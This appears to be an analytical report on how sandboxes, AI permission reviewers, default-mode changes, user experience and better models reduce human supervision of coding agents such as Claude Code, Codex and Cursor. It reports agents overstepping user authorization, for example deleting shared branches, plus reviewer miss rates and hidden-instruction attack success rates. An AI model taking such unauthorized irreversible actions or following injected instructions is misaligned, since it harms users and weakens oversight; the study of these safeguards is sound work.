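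Watching an agent and interrupting it works better for quality control than for preventing damage. An agent may spend ten minutes on a bad approach, which gives a watching developer plenty of time to press Escape. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it, so even an attentive user gives up some protection by replacing approvals with interruptions.

Outside data support part of Anthropic's account. Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate in their Claude Code sessions stayed stable over time, even as developers handed over more of the writing. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But the dataset kept adding new projects, so the interruption rate among experienced users could have risen or fallen while the average stayed stable.

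A user can interrupt an agent without having watched it work. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its tool calls. A user who stops the agent there may just be rejecting the plan.

These data make it plausible that some experienced users actively monitor their agents, but they don't show that monitoring has made up for the approvals those users no longer give.

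### Growth in the longest turns

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout Anthropic's study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January.

Turns this long are rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has around four turns. At that rate, a user would see one of these long turns about once every 250 sessions on average. The growth is therefore weak evidence of how most people use the agent.

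The users behind these long turns may not have auto-approved anything. Anthropic's article on autonomy doesn't say whether a turn's length includes the time spent waiting for the user to answer a permission prompt. If it does, some of the longest turns could come from users who approve every action by hand but had left their desks.

The software-analytics company Jellyfish measured Claude Code runs among its customers. *AI Agent Autonomy* gives longer run durations than the other two datasets, partly because of Jellyfish's counting method.

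| | Median | 99.9th percentile | How the measurement affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | From under 25 to over 45 minutes | Covers all interactive Claude Code use |
| Baumann and colleagues, data to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes | Covers open-source developers who chose to share their sessions |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes | Includes idle gaps and adds a minute to every turn |

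Because of the added minute, no turn in Jellyfish's data can be shorter than one minute, so its median is the lowest value possible and could be consistent with both of the other medians. The 94-minute figure is not evidence of a doubling since January, because the customers and definitions differ.

Jellyfish also examined a small sample of its longest runs. One had been running for over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. In another, the agent checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. A three-hour run like these may involve less to supervise than a busy five-minute run.

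### The argument from smooth growth

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that it should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause, and infers that growing trust and other factors also contributed.

The conclusion is probably right, but the curve's smoothness is weak evidence for it. The chart shows a seven-day average, which spreads a sudden jump over a week. Users also take time to adopt a new model and find out what it can do. If a model made 45-minute turns possible and another sixth of heavy users began trying them each week, the curve would climb for six weeks, even though only the model had changed.

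The period also offers few chances to see a jump. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released near the start of the chart, so there is almost no earlier data to compare it with. The lack of a jump would also count against checkpoints and the sandbox, which were released on particular days that autumn too.

Jellyfish Research did find something like a jump in turn length. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 held at around 70 to 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes soon after the model's first use, and settled near 90. Jellyfish concludes that the new model extended long runs, but 90 minutes is within the older model's range. The peak may reflect early users testing the new model's limits, or a small number of turns in the first weeks.

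The decline after mid-January is better evidence that model capability isn't the only thing affecting turn length, since the models presumably didn't get worse. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this may have changed the mix of sessions. If newcomers produced half of all turns and none of the very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of established users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then fall even if established users worked as before.

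The same effect can work in the other direction. The figure reaches 45 minutes when one turn in 1,000 lasts at least that long. If one in 2,000 already did, the figure would reach 45 minutes if the users responsible doubled their share of all turns, even if no one left an agent running for longer than before.

### Fewer interventions and more success

Better models could reduce supervision by giving users less to correct. Anthropic's figures for its own staff fit this explanation. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

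The word "interventions" probably covers more than interruptions. Customers interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, and at that rate a session would need 60 to 108 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions. A typical customer session has about four turns. Staff may have unusually long sessions, but the count could also include follow-up instructions or answers to permission prompts. If it includes answers to prompts, the sandbox may have contributed to the fall in interventions, since it was introduced in the middle of this period and removed most of the staff's prompts.

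The success rate helps to rule out the possibility that staff stopped correcting an agent that was no better than before, because success should then have fallen. But it can't show that they were still paying as much attention. Suppose that in August the agent completed 20% of hard tasks alone and another 10% only because people corrected it, and that in December it completed 58% alone and 2% because of corrections. Total success would have doubled from 30% to 60%, even though people rescued far fewer tasks.

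Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded. An agent can also succeed at a task without being safe, for example by fixing the bug it was given but deleting something else on the way. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the average for interventions appears to cover all sessions.

A better model might also need less watching because it is better at stopping for clarification when needed. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues instead found more interruptions (4.5% of turns) than questions from the agent (about 3%). The two datasets cover different users and may count questions differently, so it isn't clear how far users can rely on the agent to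 stop on its own.

When Claude Code stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and sought approval or confirmation before acting only 11% of the time. A developer who relies on Claude Code to stop and ask gets more help deciding what to build than catching a harmful command.

### Larger tasks and more agents at once

People may also leave agents alone because they now give them larger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analyzed how individuals, organizations and OpenAI employees used OpenAI's Codex. The table shows their results beside those of Anthropic's expertise report.

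| Measure | Change or level | Bearing on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Codex users who sent at least one task worth eight or more hours of human work | 2.1% in December 2025, 25.6% in May 2026 | None directly, because it measures the size of the task |
| Codex users with three or more agents running at once at some point in a week | Over 10% in June 2026 | Some, because they must divide their attention |
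| Daily Codex running time of the 99th-percentile OpenAI employee | About 38 hours in early April 2026, 71 hours in June | Strong for these few people, who can't watch it all |
| Estimated value of the average Claude Code session | Up 27% from October 2025 to April 2026 | None directly |
| Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software | 14% in October 2025, 21% in April 2026 | None directly, but mistakes may reach live systems |

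The rise in eight-hour tasks is about twelvefold from December, or nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. Eight hours is a model's estimate of how long an experienced person would need for the task, so the agent might finish it in 20 minutes while the user watches. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

The measure counts anyone who sends at least one large request in a month, so it also rises when people send more requests of every kind. If all users were alike and the share of large requests had stayed constant, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole increase. Heavier use probably explains some of the increase, but users also seem to have become more ambitious.

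Running several agents at once bears more directly on supervision, because a developer can closely follow only one at a time. But Johnston and colleagues count each user's weekly peak and include any overlap of more than 30 seconds, so a person who once started three jobs in quick succession would count as running three agents at once. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied. Inside the company, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point.

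The running times of the heaviest users are stronger evidence that agents run unattended. An employee who accumulates 71 hours in a day has an average of about three agents working around the clock. Someone who spent ten hours a day watching one agent at a time would see at most 14% of that work. The total includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, but it would have to be far smaller for one person to follow all of the work. The median OpenAI employee, with 2.5 hours of running time, could in principle watch everything.

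These employees are unusual because they know the technology well and face no usage limits. Their habits may show where other users are heading, but not how those users supervise agents now.

Developers who manage several agents also report that supervising them is hard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding. If developers' attention is limited, adding agents could reduce the supervision each one gets, even if developers spend more total time supervising.

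Anthropic's data on customer-built agents link task size to supervision more directly. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these as upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The data compare different tasks at one time, so they can't show that the same users became less involved as their tasks grew. They do suggest that approving every step becomes impractical on long jobs, with or without a sandbox.

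Jellyfish Research reports an apparently stronger result, with low supervision in 9% of ordinary turns but 83% of the longest 0.1%. However, it defines supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the user is actively involved, so supervision falls almost automatically as turns get longer. One minute of typing is half of the turn if the agent then works for one minute, but about 1% if it works for 94. The measure also misses users who watch without typing.

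### Knowing the subject rather than the tool

Tenure measures familiarity with the tool, but a developer who has used Claude Code for a year can still be a beginner at a particular task. For Anthropic's expertise report, Claude rated each user's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust on this scale.

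The agent took about five actions per message from a novice, compared with 12 per message from an expert. This ratio doesn't measure how users approved those actions. An expert could send one detailed instruction and then approve all 12 actions by hand, and a novice could auto-approve all five.

The rating also depends partly on supervision. Claude considered how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Someone who catches the agent's mistakes is therefore more likely to count as an expert. The longer chains of actions are thus a poor basis for concluding that experts supervise less.

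Much of the raw gap between novices and experts may have causes other than expertise. After Anthropic controlled for factors such as the type of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per message. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

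Knowledge of the task may still make light supervision more effective. Some sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. After similar adjustments, 15% of experts' troubled sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An expert who checks the agent's work only occasionally may therefore catch more problems than a novice who reads every prompt, and auto-approval rates and turn lengths would not show this difference.

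## Changed defaults and AI reviewers that approve for the user

Supervision can also decrease because a vendor changes the default mode for new sessions. After the update, a developer who never opens the settings answers fewer approval prompts, even though her experience and her trust in the agent haven't changed.

### Cursor's switch to automatic runs

Cursor released version 2.0 in October 2025 (Holguin, 2025, *Cursor 2.0 introduces Composer, its first coding model, and parallel agent workflows*). This version began running shell commands that were not on the user's allowlist in a sandbox without approval. Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog* describes this as the default on macOS. Cursor explained on its forum that users who wanted to approve every action had to select "Ask Every Time" in the settings.

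Claude Code's sandbox arrived in the same month, but users had to turn it on, and some of those who did probably already wanted fewer approval prompts. Cursor's sandbox also reached people who did not want fewer prompts. After the update, one user complained in the forum thread *2.0* that the sandbox now ran everything, and vowed never to let the agent run any command it liked, "sandboxed or not".

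### How auto mode became Claude Code's starting mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's AI-reviewer setting, as an option and made it the default about five months later. This timeline comes from Anthropic's launch post, changelog and *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and from the August announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode | Users covered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview | Team plan |
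| 18–22 May | Optional | Pro plan added |
| 10 July | Optional, no longer a preview | All users |
| 14 August | Starting mode | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 25 September | Starting mode | Interactive sessions through other companies' cloud services, or with usage reporting off |
| 28 September | Starting mode | Terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |

*Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) and Anthropic's documentation both link the last step to version 2.1.283. Anthropic extended the change to some sessions run from a script on 29 September, but reversed that extension on 16 October.

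The new default applies only to people who haven't chosen a mode. It could have changed at most 75% of interactive sessions, since 25% were already starting in bypass mode. The true share must be lower, because some users had already switched to auto mode or picked another setting. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of these users.

The change also added a check for some users. Auto mode sets aside standing rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python program. As many as half of the people using Claude Code's command-line version may have had such a rule. Commands that used to run without review under these rules now go to the AI reviewer, so these users can see fewer prompts even though more of their agents' commands are checked.

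The word "default" can be confusing in usage data from this period. Claude Code called its manual-approval mode "default" until version 2.1.200, according to the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, and still accepts that name in settings files. A session set to "default" therefore requires manual approval, even in versions that start in auto mode.

### What an AI reviewer decides

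Claude Code's reviewer checks whether the user has authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The reviewer should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the vague request may have referred only to the copies on the user's own machine.

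The built-in rules cover four kinds of action: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping the usual checks on shared systems. They exempt routine work, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

To save time, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions this first pass flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's justifications don't affect its decision.

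The reviewer in Codex also considers the user's request, along with the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Trębacz and colleagues write that it can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. The wording of a request therefore matters more than it does under manual approval. A developer who writes "delete the old test database" rather than "tidy up the test setup" has in effect approved the deletion in advance.

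The user learns of a refusal only if the agent asks for help or refusals build up. If they build up in a run with no user to ask, the run ends. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included a refusal.

Anthropic has also replaced some of the remaining prompts with automatic refusals. Since 22 October, bypass mode in the desktop app and VS Code has immediately refused certain dangerous deletions so that unattended sessions can continue. A setting added on 6 November refuses any action that would otherwise wait for approval. An agent with that setting on never stops for permission, but it may do less than one whose user approves every request.

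### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

OpenAI released Auto-review, its reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent continued with a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

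The same numbers show how often the user would have to answer under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Actions that wait for the user | Average number of actions per stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 10,000 | 1 |
| Sandbox, with the user approving anything outside it | 720 | 14 |
| Sandbox, with a reviewer judging anything outside it | 3 | 3,333 |

The sandbox accounts for 9,280 of the 9,997 prompts removed, or 93%, and the reviewer accounts for the other 7%. But the reviewer has the larger proportional effect. The sandbox cuts stops by a factor of about 14, and the reviewer then cuts the remaining stops by a factor of 240.

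The second comparison matters more for unattended runs. If stops occurred independently, a run of 200 actions with only the sandbox would have about one chance in three million of finishing without one (0.928²⁰⁰). Adding the reviewer would raise the chance to 94% (0.9997²⁰⁰). Stops tend to cluster, so the real gap is smaller, but the reviewer still allows a developer to leave the agent running overnight, while the sandbox mainly reduces how often she has to click to approve an action.

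The 93% also depends on counting the sandbox first. If OpenAI had used the reviewer without a sandbox, and the reviewer had still passed three in every 720 actions to the user, about 42 of the 10,000 actions would have needed the user's approval. Adding the sandbox would then have removed only 39 more prompts, although it would still have limited the damage from a wrong approval. Either safeguard can remove most of the prompts by itself, so there is no single correct way to divide the reduction between them.

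Few agents ask for approval before every action. If half of the 10,000 actions were file reads that never needed approval, the count would start at 5,000, and the sandbox's share of the reduction would drop from 93% to 86%. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

By 30 April 2026, about a week after the public release, most of the Codex Desktop token use within OpenAI came from Auto-review mode. People who run agents for hours use more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a minority of the staff could account for most of that use. Some of them may not have chosen the mode. In an article of 8 May on its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) published a company configuration that turns Auto-review on and requires the sandbox. Two of Anthropic's staff told the blogger Simon Willison that "almost every single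 person" there uses auto mode, but it is also the internal default, which makes this weaker evidence that people chose it.

### Supervision that vendors meant to reduce

Vendors are open about wanting safeguards to reduce supervision. Anthropic tells users that a tight perimeter lets them relax oversight, and writes that its ready-made container for Claude Code "exists precisely so that the agent can run unattended". Docker titled its sandbox announcement "Run Agents in YOLO Mode, Safely" and headed one section "You Stop Worrying About Damage". OpenAI says Auto-review gives it more confidence in long tasks "without synchronous human oversight".

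If a safeguard leads users to supervise less, that is an effect of the safeguard even when its designers intended it. If a developer would otherwise have approved each command by hand, but leaves her agent unattended because it runs in Anthropic's container, the container has caused her to supervise less. If she would have run bypass mode on her laptop anyway, the container has made her safer without changing how much she supervises. The vendors' statements can't show which kind of developer is more common.

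The developer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. told Anthropic that "only auto mode enables this kind of workload". Bypass mode would also have let the agent work through the night, but the developer may have been unwilling to use it, or the developer's company may not have allowed it. If so, the developer left the agent unattended because auto mode's reviewer was available.

By changing a default, a vendor can relax oversight without users deciding anything. Claude Code had a bypass mode for at least a year before August 2026, but Anthropic never made it the default. Anthropic switched the default to auto mode only after months of tests that, in its view, showed auto mode to be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It also cites commercial benefits, such as more output per developer, but it seems unlikely to have removed most prompts for everyone with nothing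 to replace them. The AI reviewer was therefore probably necessary for the new default, and so for the resulting fall in prompts among users who never changed their settings.

### Whether a reviewer protects better than a tired person

Vendors answer worries about lost oversight by arguing that the oversight was poor. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The rest of this table is based on Anthropic's figures for the overlap between the two.

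| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the AI reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone, so adding an inattentive person made almost no difference in this artificial setting. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

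Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode sessions may still not be safer overall, because these percentages don't account for how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged. For example, if they had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 3,000 of 100,000 in auto mode, there would be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so its users may have differed from the rest.

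The AI reviewer may catch less than a careful person would. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so the reviewer may have missed some actions that a person had stopped. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

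OpenAI's tests of Auto-review gave similar results. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions and approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved.

Some of the safety that a vendor credits to its reviewer can come from the model itself. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how often hidden instructions in web pages and other content could make an agent act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate in bypass mode was 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left for the reviewer to catch. The difference was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. However, full access also switches off the sandbox, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

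A sandbox boundary is easier to justify because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Anthropic argues that if login keys never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whatever the user or the agent decides. For Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't expect people without technical training to assess shell commands, so it relied on an isolated virtual machine.

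However, developers at a prompt also notice when the agent has misunderstood the task, which is a more common reason for stepping in than danger. A reviewer that checks for harm will let a clumsy but harmless approach continue. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. These users may have been more productive to begin with. If auto mode accounts for even part of the increase, users have more finished code to check and have seen less of how the agent wrote it.

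## Separating the effect of safeguards from familiarity and capability

Claude Code users were gaining experience during the same months that Anthropic was adding checkpoints, a sandbox and better models. Any of these four changes could have raised auto-approval.

### Launches during the usage data

The table lists the main launches during the five months covered by Anthropic's experience data (19 September 2025 to 18 February 2026) and the six months after. Most of the dates come from the vendors, including GitHub (2026) for Copilot's sandbox. The date for Codex's Windows sandbox comes from Neowin's *OpenAI releases the much-awaited Codex app for Windows* (2026), and the date for Cursor's AI reviewer comes from VibeCodeHQ.

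| Date | Safeguard | Models and other changes | During the experience data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Code checkpoints | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| October 2025 | Cursor sandbox on Macs | Cursor's Composer model, up to eight agents in parallel | Yes |
| 20 October 2025 | Claude Code sandbox | – | Yes |
| November 2025 | Kiro checkpoints | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Cursor sandbox on Linux | – | Yes |
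| January 2026 | Cursor sandbox starts to reach Windows | Claude Code's user base starts to double | Yes |
| February 2026 | Cursor sandbox allows common package installs | Claude Opus 4.6, Composer 1.5 | Partly |
| 4 March 2026 | Codex sandbox for Windows | Codex app for Windows | No |
| 24 March 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | – | No |
| April 2026 | Codex Auto-review | – | No |
| 29 May 2026 | Cursor Auto-review | – | No |
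| 2 June 2026 | Copilot sandbox on the user's machine, off by default | – | No |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes Claude Code's starting mode on most plans | – | No |

A developer who signed up for Claude Code on 20 September and ran five sessions a day would have reached her 50th session on 29 September, the day checkpoints and Sonnet 4.5 arrived. Her 150th would have fallen on 19 October, the day before the sandbox arrived. By her 750th, on 16 February, she would also have had Opus 4.6. If she auto-approved more in February than in September, we couldn't tell from her record alone whether practice, safeguards or better models had caused the increase.

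A rise in auto-approval over time among all users could produce a curve like Anthropic's. Suppose the share of sessions that users auto-approve rises steadily from 10% in late September to 40% in mid-February, regardless of their experience. If newcomers' sessions are spread evenly over the period, they average 25%. But nobody can reach a 750th session until February, so those sessions average 40%. A chart of auto-approval by experience would climb from 25% to 40% even though experience had no effect.

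Anthropic could test this by comparing users who had the same amount of experience at different dates. A developer who joined in January had checkpoints and the sandbox from her first session. If only experience matters, her first 50 sessions should look like those of someone who joined in September. If safeguards or newer models matter, she should auto-approve more from the start. The published curve pools all sign-up dates, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

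The sandbox was available for 121 of the 152 days in which people could sign up, and Claude Code was growing quickly, so most of the newcomers in the data must have had both safeguards available from the start. They still auto-approved only about 20% of their sessions, which counts against a large effect of the date. Having a sandbox available was evidently not enough to raise that share to 40%.

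But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and users may discover it as they gain experience. If a developer finds the setting after 200 sessions, turns it on and stops seeing most permission prompts, experience and the sandbox have both contributed to the change, and neither alone is the real cause.

The time of year also affects users' behavior, independently of the product. Anthropic suggests that users may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the winter holidays, which could shorten their longest turns.

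### What each explanation predicts

Comparing users by sign-up date still wouldn't separate the effect of safeguards from that of better models, because both arrived over time. A better test would use periods when only the safeguard changes, and would include actions it doesn't cover. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for a sandbox that removes approval prompts for commands run inside it.

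| Explanation | When the sandbox arrives | For actions outside the sandbox | When the sandbox is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox removes prompts | Prompts fall at once | No change | Prompts return at once |
| Risk compensation | Users watch less once they believe damage is contained | No change, unless users overestimate the sandbox | Users watch more again |
| Approval fatigue | Fewer users turn to bypass mode | Users refuse more bad requests | Attention wears down again |
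| Experience | No sudden change | Auto-approval keeps rising with use | Habits persist |
| Better models | No change unless a new model arrives too | Auto-approval rises as models improve | No change |
| Changed defaults | A jump only if the sandbox is on by default | A change only if the new default covers them | No change unless the default changes back |
| Changing user base | No change in any one user | The average moves but individuals don't | No change in any one user |

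Anthropic's and Cursor's own figures show the predicted immediate fall in prompts, but the other 20 of these 21 predictions have not been measured. Published data do bear on some further predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | People who use more safeguards give agents more autonomy | Contradicted as a strong general pattern, unmeasured for sandboxes |
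| Approval fatigue | People catch fewer dangerous commands after many prompts | Observed among paid testers |
| Approval fatigue | People read more carefully when harmless prompts disappear | Contradicted in one small experiment outside coding |
| Experience | Auto-approval rises with the number of sessions | Observed, but dates and users changed too |
| Better models | The longest turns lengthen suddenly when a model arrives | Contradicted by Anthropic's smooth curve, partly observed by Jellyfish |
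| Changed defaults | Auto-approval jumps among people who never chose a setting | Unmeasured |
| Changing user base | Averages shift when many newcomers arrive | Observed, if newcomers explain why the longest turns shortened in early 2026 |

The most informative test would be to switch the sandbox off and tell developers it is off. Those who relaxed because of the sandbox should become careful again, while those who relaxed through long practice should carry on as before. Responses to the remaining prompts are harder to interpret. Less fatigue from prompts should lead people to refuse more bad requests, but overconfidence in the sandbox should lead them to refuse fewer, so an unchanged refusal rate could mean that neither effect occurred or that the two cancelled out.

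### Cursor's rollout as a natural experiment

Cursor released its sandbox on Macs first, then Linux, then Windows, so for a time some developers had the sandbox while others used much the same product without it.

| System | When the sandbox arrived | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | October 2025, on by default | Individual paid plans had it before team and enterprise plans |
| Linux | December 2025 | Needed a recent system and sometimes extra setup |
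| Windows, through WSL2 | By late January 2026 for at least one user | Needed a Linux system running inside Windows |
| Windows, without WSL2 | Still unsupported later in 2026 | Some users met a faulty version in February |

The macOS date is the best supported. Cursor tested the sandbox in version 1.7, which AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.7 adds prompt autocomplete, agent Hooks, team rules, shareable deeplinks* (2025) covered in October. Cursor then made it the default on Macs in version 2.0, according to its *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* cites a 4 November article about leaks in the sandbox.

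The Linux date is less certain. In December, Cursor's *Enterprise Insights, Billing Groups, Service Accounts, and Improved Security Controls* (2025) announced Linux support in a list of features for enterprise customers. But in the forum thread *Bug*, a Cursor employee told a user of a February release that the sandbox officially supported only macOS. At about the same time, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal, the company's post of 18 February described the rollout as complete on all three systems.

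According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the sandbox requires WSL2 on Windows, which runs Linux inside Windows. In *WSL*, a WSL2 user named dmschlot lacked the sandbox option on 23 January but had it by the 29th, the date of the last reply in Cursor's forum index. Employees explained in *Sandboxed shell commands return no exit status* that shell commands had no working sandbox without WSL2. Staff still described Windows as unsupported in *[3.19.7 regression] Windows stdio MCP fails*, a thread about a later version.

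The cleanest comparison is therefore between Macs and the other systems from October to December 2025. The following numbers are invented.

| Share of sessions with auto-approval | Before Cursor 2.0 | After Cursor 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macs, where the sandbox arrived | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Linux and Windows, where it had not | 28% | 36% | +8 points |

Auto-approval rose by 15 points on Macs, which had the sandbox. It also rose by 8 points where there was no sandbox, perhaps because of the Composer model, parallel agents or growing experience. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 7 points for the sandbox's effect.

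The estimate assumes that auto-approval on Macs would also have risen by 8 points without the sandbox. The two groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have followed the same trend. If both groups would have grown by the same proportion instead, Macs would have reached 38.6% without the sandbox (30 × 36/28), and the effect would be slightly smaller, at 6.4 points.

The assumption would fail if auto-approval was already rising faster among Mac users, for example because they try new models sooner. Cursor could check this in data from the months before the sandbox arrived. If auto-approval had been rising by 4 points more per period on Macs than elsewhere, only 3 of the 7 points could be attributed to the sandbox.

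It would also fail if the sandbox changed behavior on machines that didn't have it. In *Sandbox option is missing in Auto-run mode on Ubuntu*, Dang_Tran reports having the same version of Cursor on a Mac with the sandbox option and a Linux machine without it. Such a user could get used to uninterrupted work on the Mac and then loosen the settings on the Linux machine. If such habits caused 3 points of the 8-point rise on other machines, the rise without any sandbox would have been 5 points, and the sandbox's true effect on Macs would be 10 points.

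A second comparison could help check the result by comparing Mac users on individual plans with those whose team or enterprise plans got the sandbox later. It removes differences between operating systems, but adds differences between people who choose their own tools and people whose employers choose for them. If both comparisons gave about 7 points, the estimate would be much more convincing.

Cursor 2.0 also stopped prompting users to approve sandboxed commands, so even a reliable 7-point effect would not by itself be evidence of risk compensation. To detect a change in attitude, Cursor would have to measure behavior the sandbox didn't control, such as how often people auto-approved calls to outside tools connected to the editor.

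The 7 points would also be an average over all Mac users, including those who didn't use the sandbox. If half of Mac users used it and the rest were unaffected, the effect among those who used it would be 14 points.

Later periods are less useful because the sandbox changed. In February 2026, Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents* let common package installs run inside the sandbox and removed a setting that had caused unexpected prompts when the agent edited certain configuration files. It also let subagents work in the background. A comparison that included that month would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of the sandbox reaching more machines.

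The comparison is even harder after May because Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* handed many of the remaining decisions to an AI reviewer. Tech Dev Notes recorded this mode as the documented default by 23 June. Cursor was also encouraging users to switch. In *Run mode not respected*, an employee told Paul_Boudreaux that a checkbox for turning on the reviewer was "an intentional nudge".

### When the sandbox stops working

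Cursor also accidentally disabled its sandbox. In late February 2026, Linux users reported in the forum thread *Terminal Sandbox Issue Linux* that it no longer started. Several had done nothing to cause this, and a Cursor employee eventually agreed that the problem was how Cursor launched the sandbox, not their system settings. Because users didn't choose to lose the sandbox, those who lost it may have differed little from those who kept it, apart from their version of Linux.

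Cursor could have examined what these people did next. In the similar case in *Bug*, an employee suggested working around the problem by either approving every action or using Run Everything, Cursor's bypass mode. Someone who had relaxed only because the sandbox contained damage should prefer to approve every action. If many people who had once answered prompts chose Run Everything instead, that would suggest that the sandbox had led them to prefer working without interruptions, even without its protection.

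The test would be imperfect. For some users the agent couldn't run commands at all, so they may have picked whichever setting got them working fastest. The employee had also just mentioned Run Everything to people who might not have thought of it. On Windows, where some users had similar trouble, the advice in *Cannot run any commands due to sandbox on windows in 2.5* was to turn automatic runs off, so a difference between the two systems could reflect different advice.

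Linux users can also be compared with each other, because Cursor's sandbox needs version 6.2 or later of the kernel, the core of the operating system. On older versions, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Users just above and just below this cutoff are probably more alike than Mac and Windows users are. But some developers will update their systems to get the sandbox, so the groups will again differ in what they want from an agent.

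### Why people who choose a sandbox differ

Comparing people who turn on a sandbox with people who don't would be much easier, but the result could be badly wrong, because people may turn on a sandbox when they already plan to leave the agent alone. For example, a developer who wants to leave an agent running overnight, and who follows Anthropic's advice on bypass mode, will set up isolation first.

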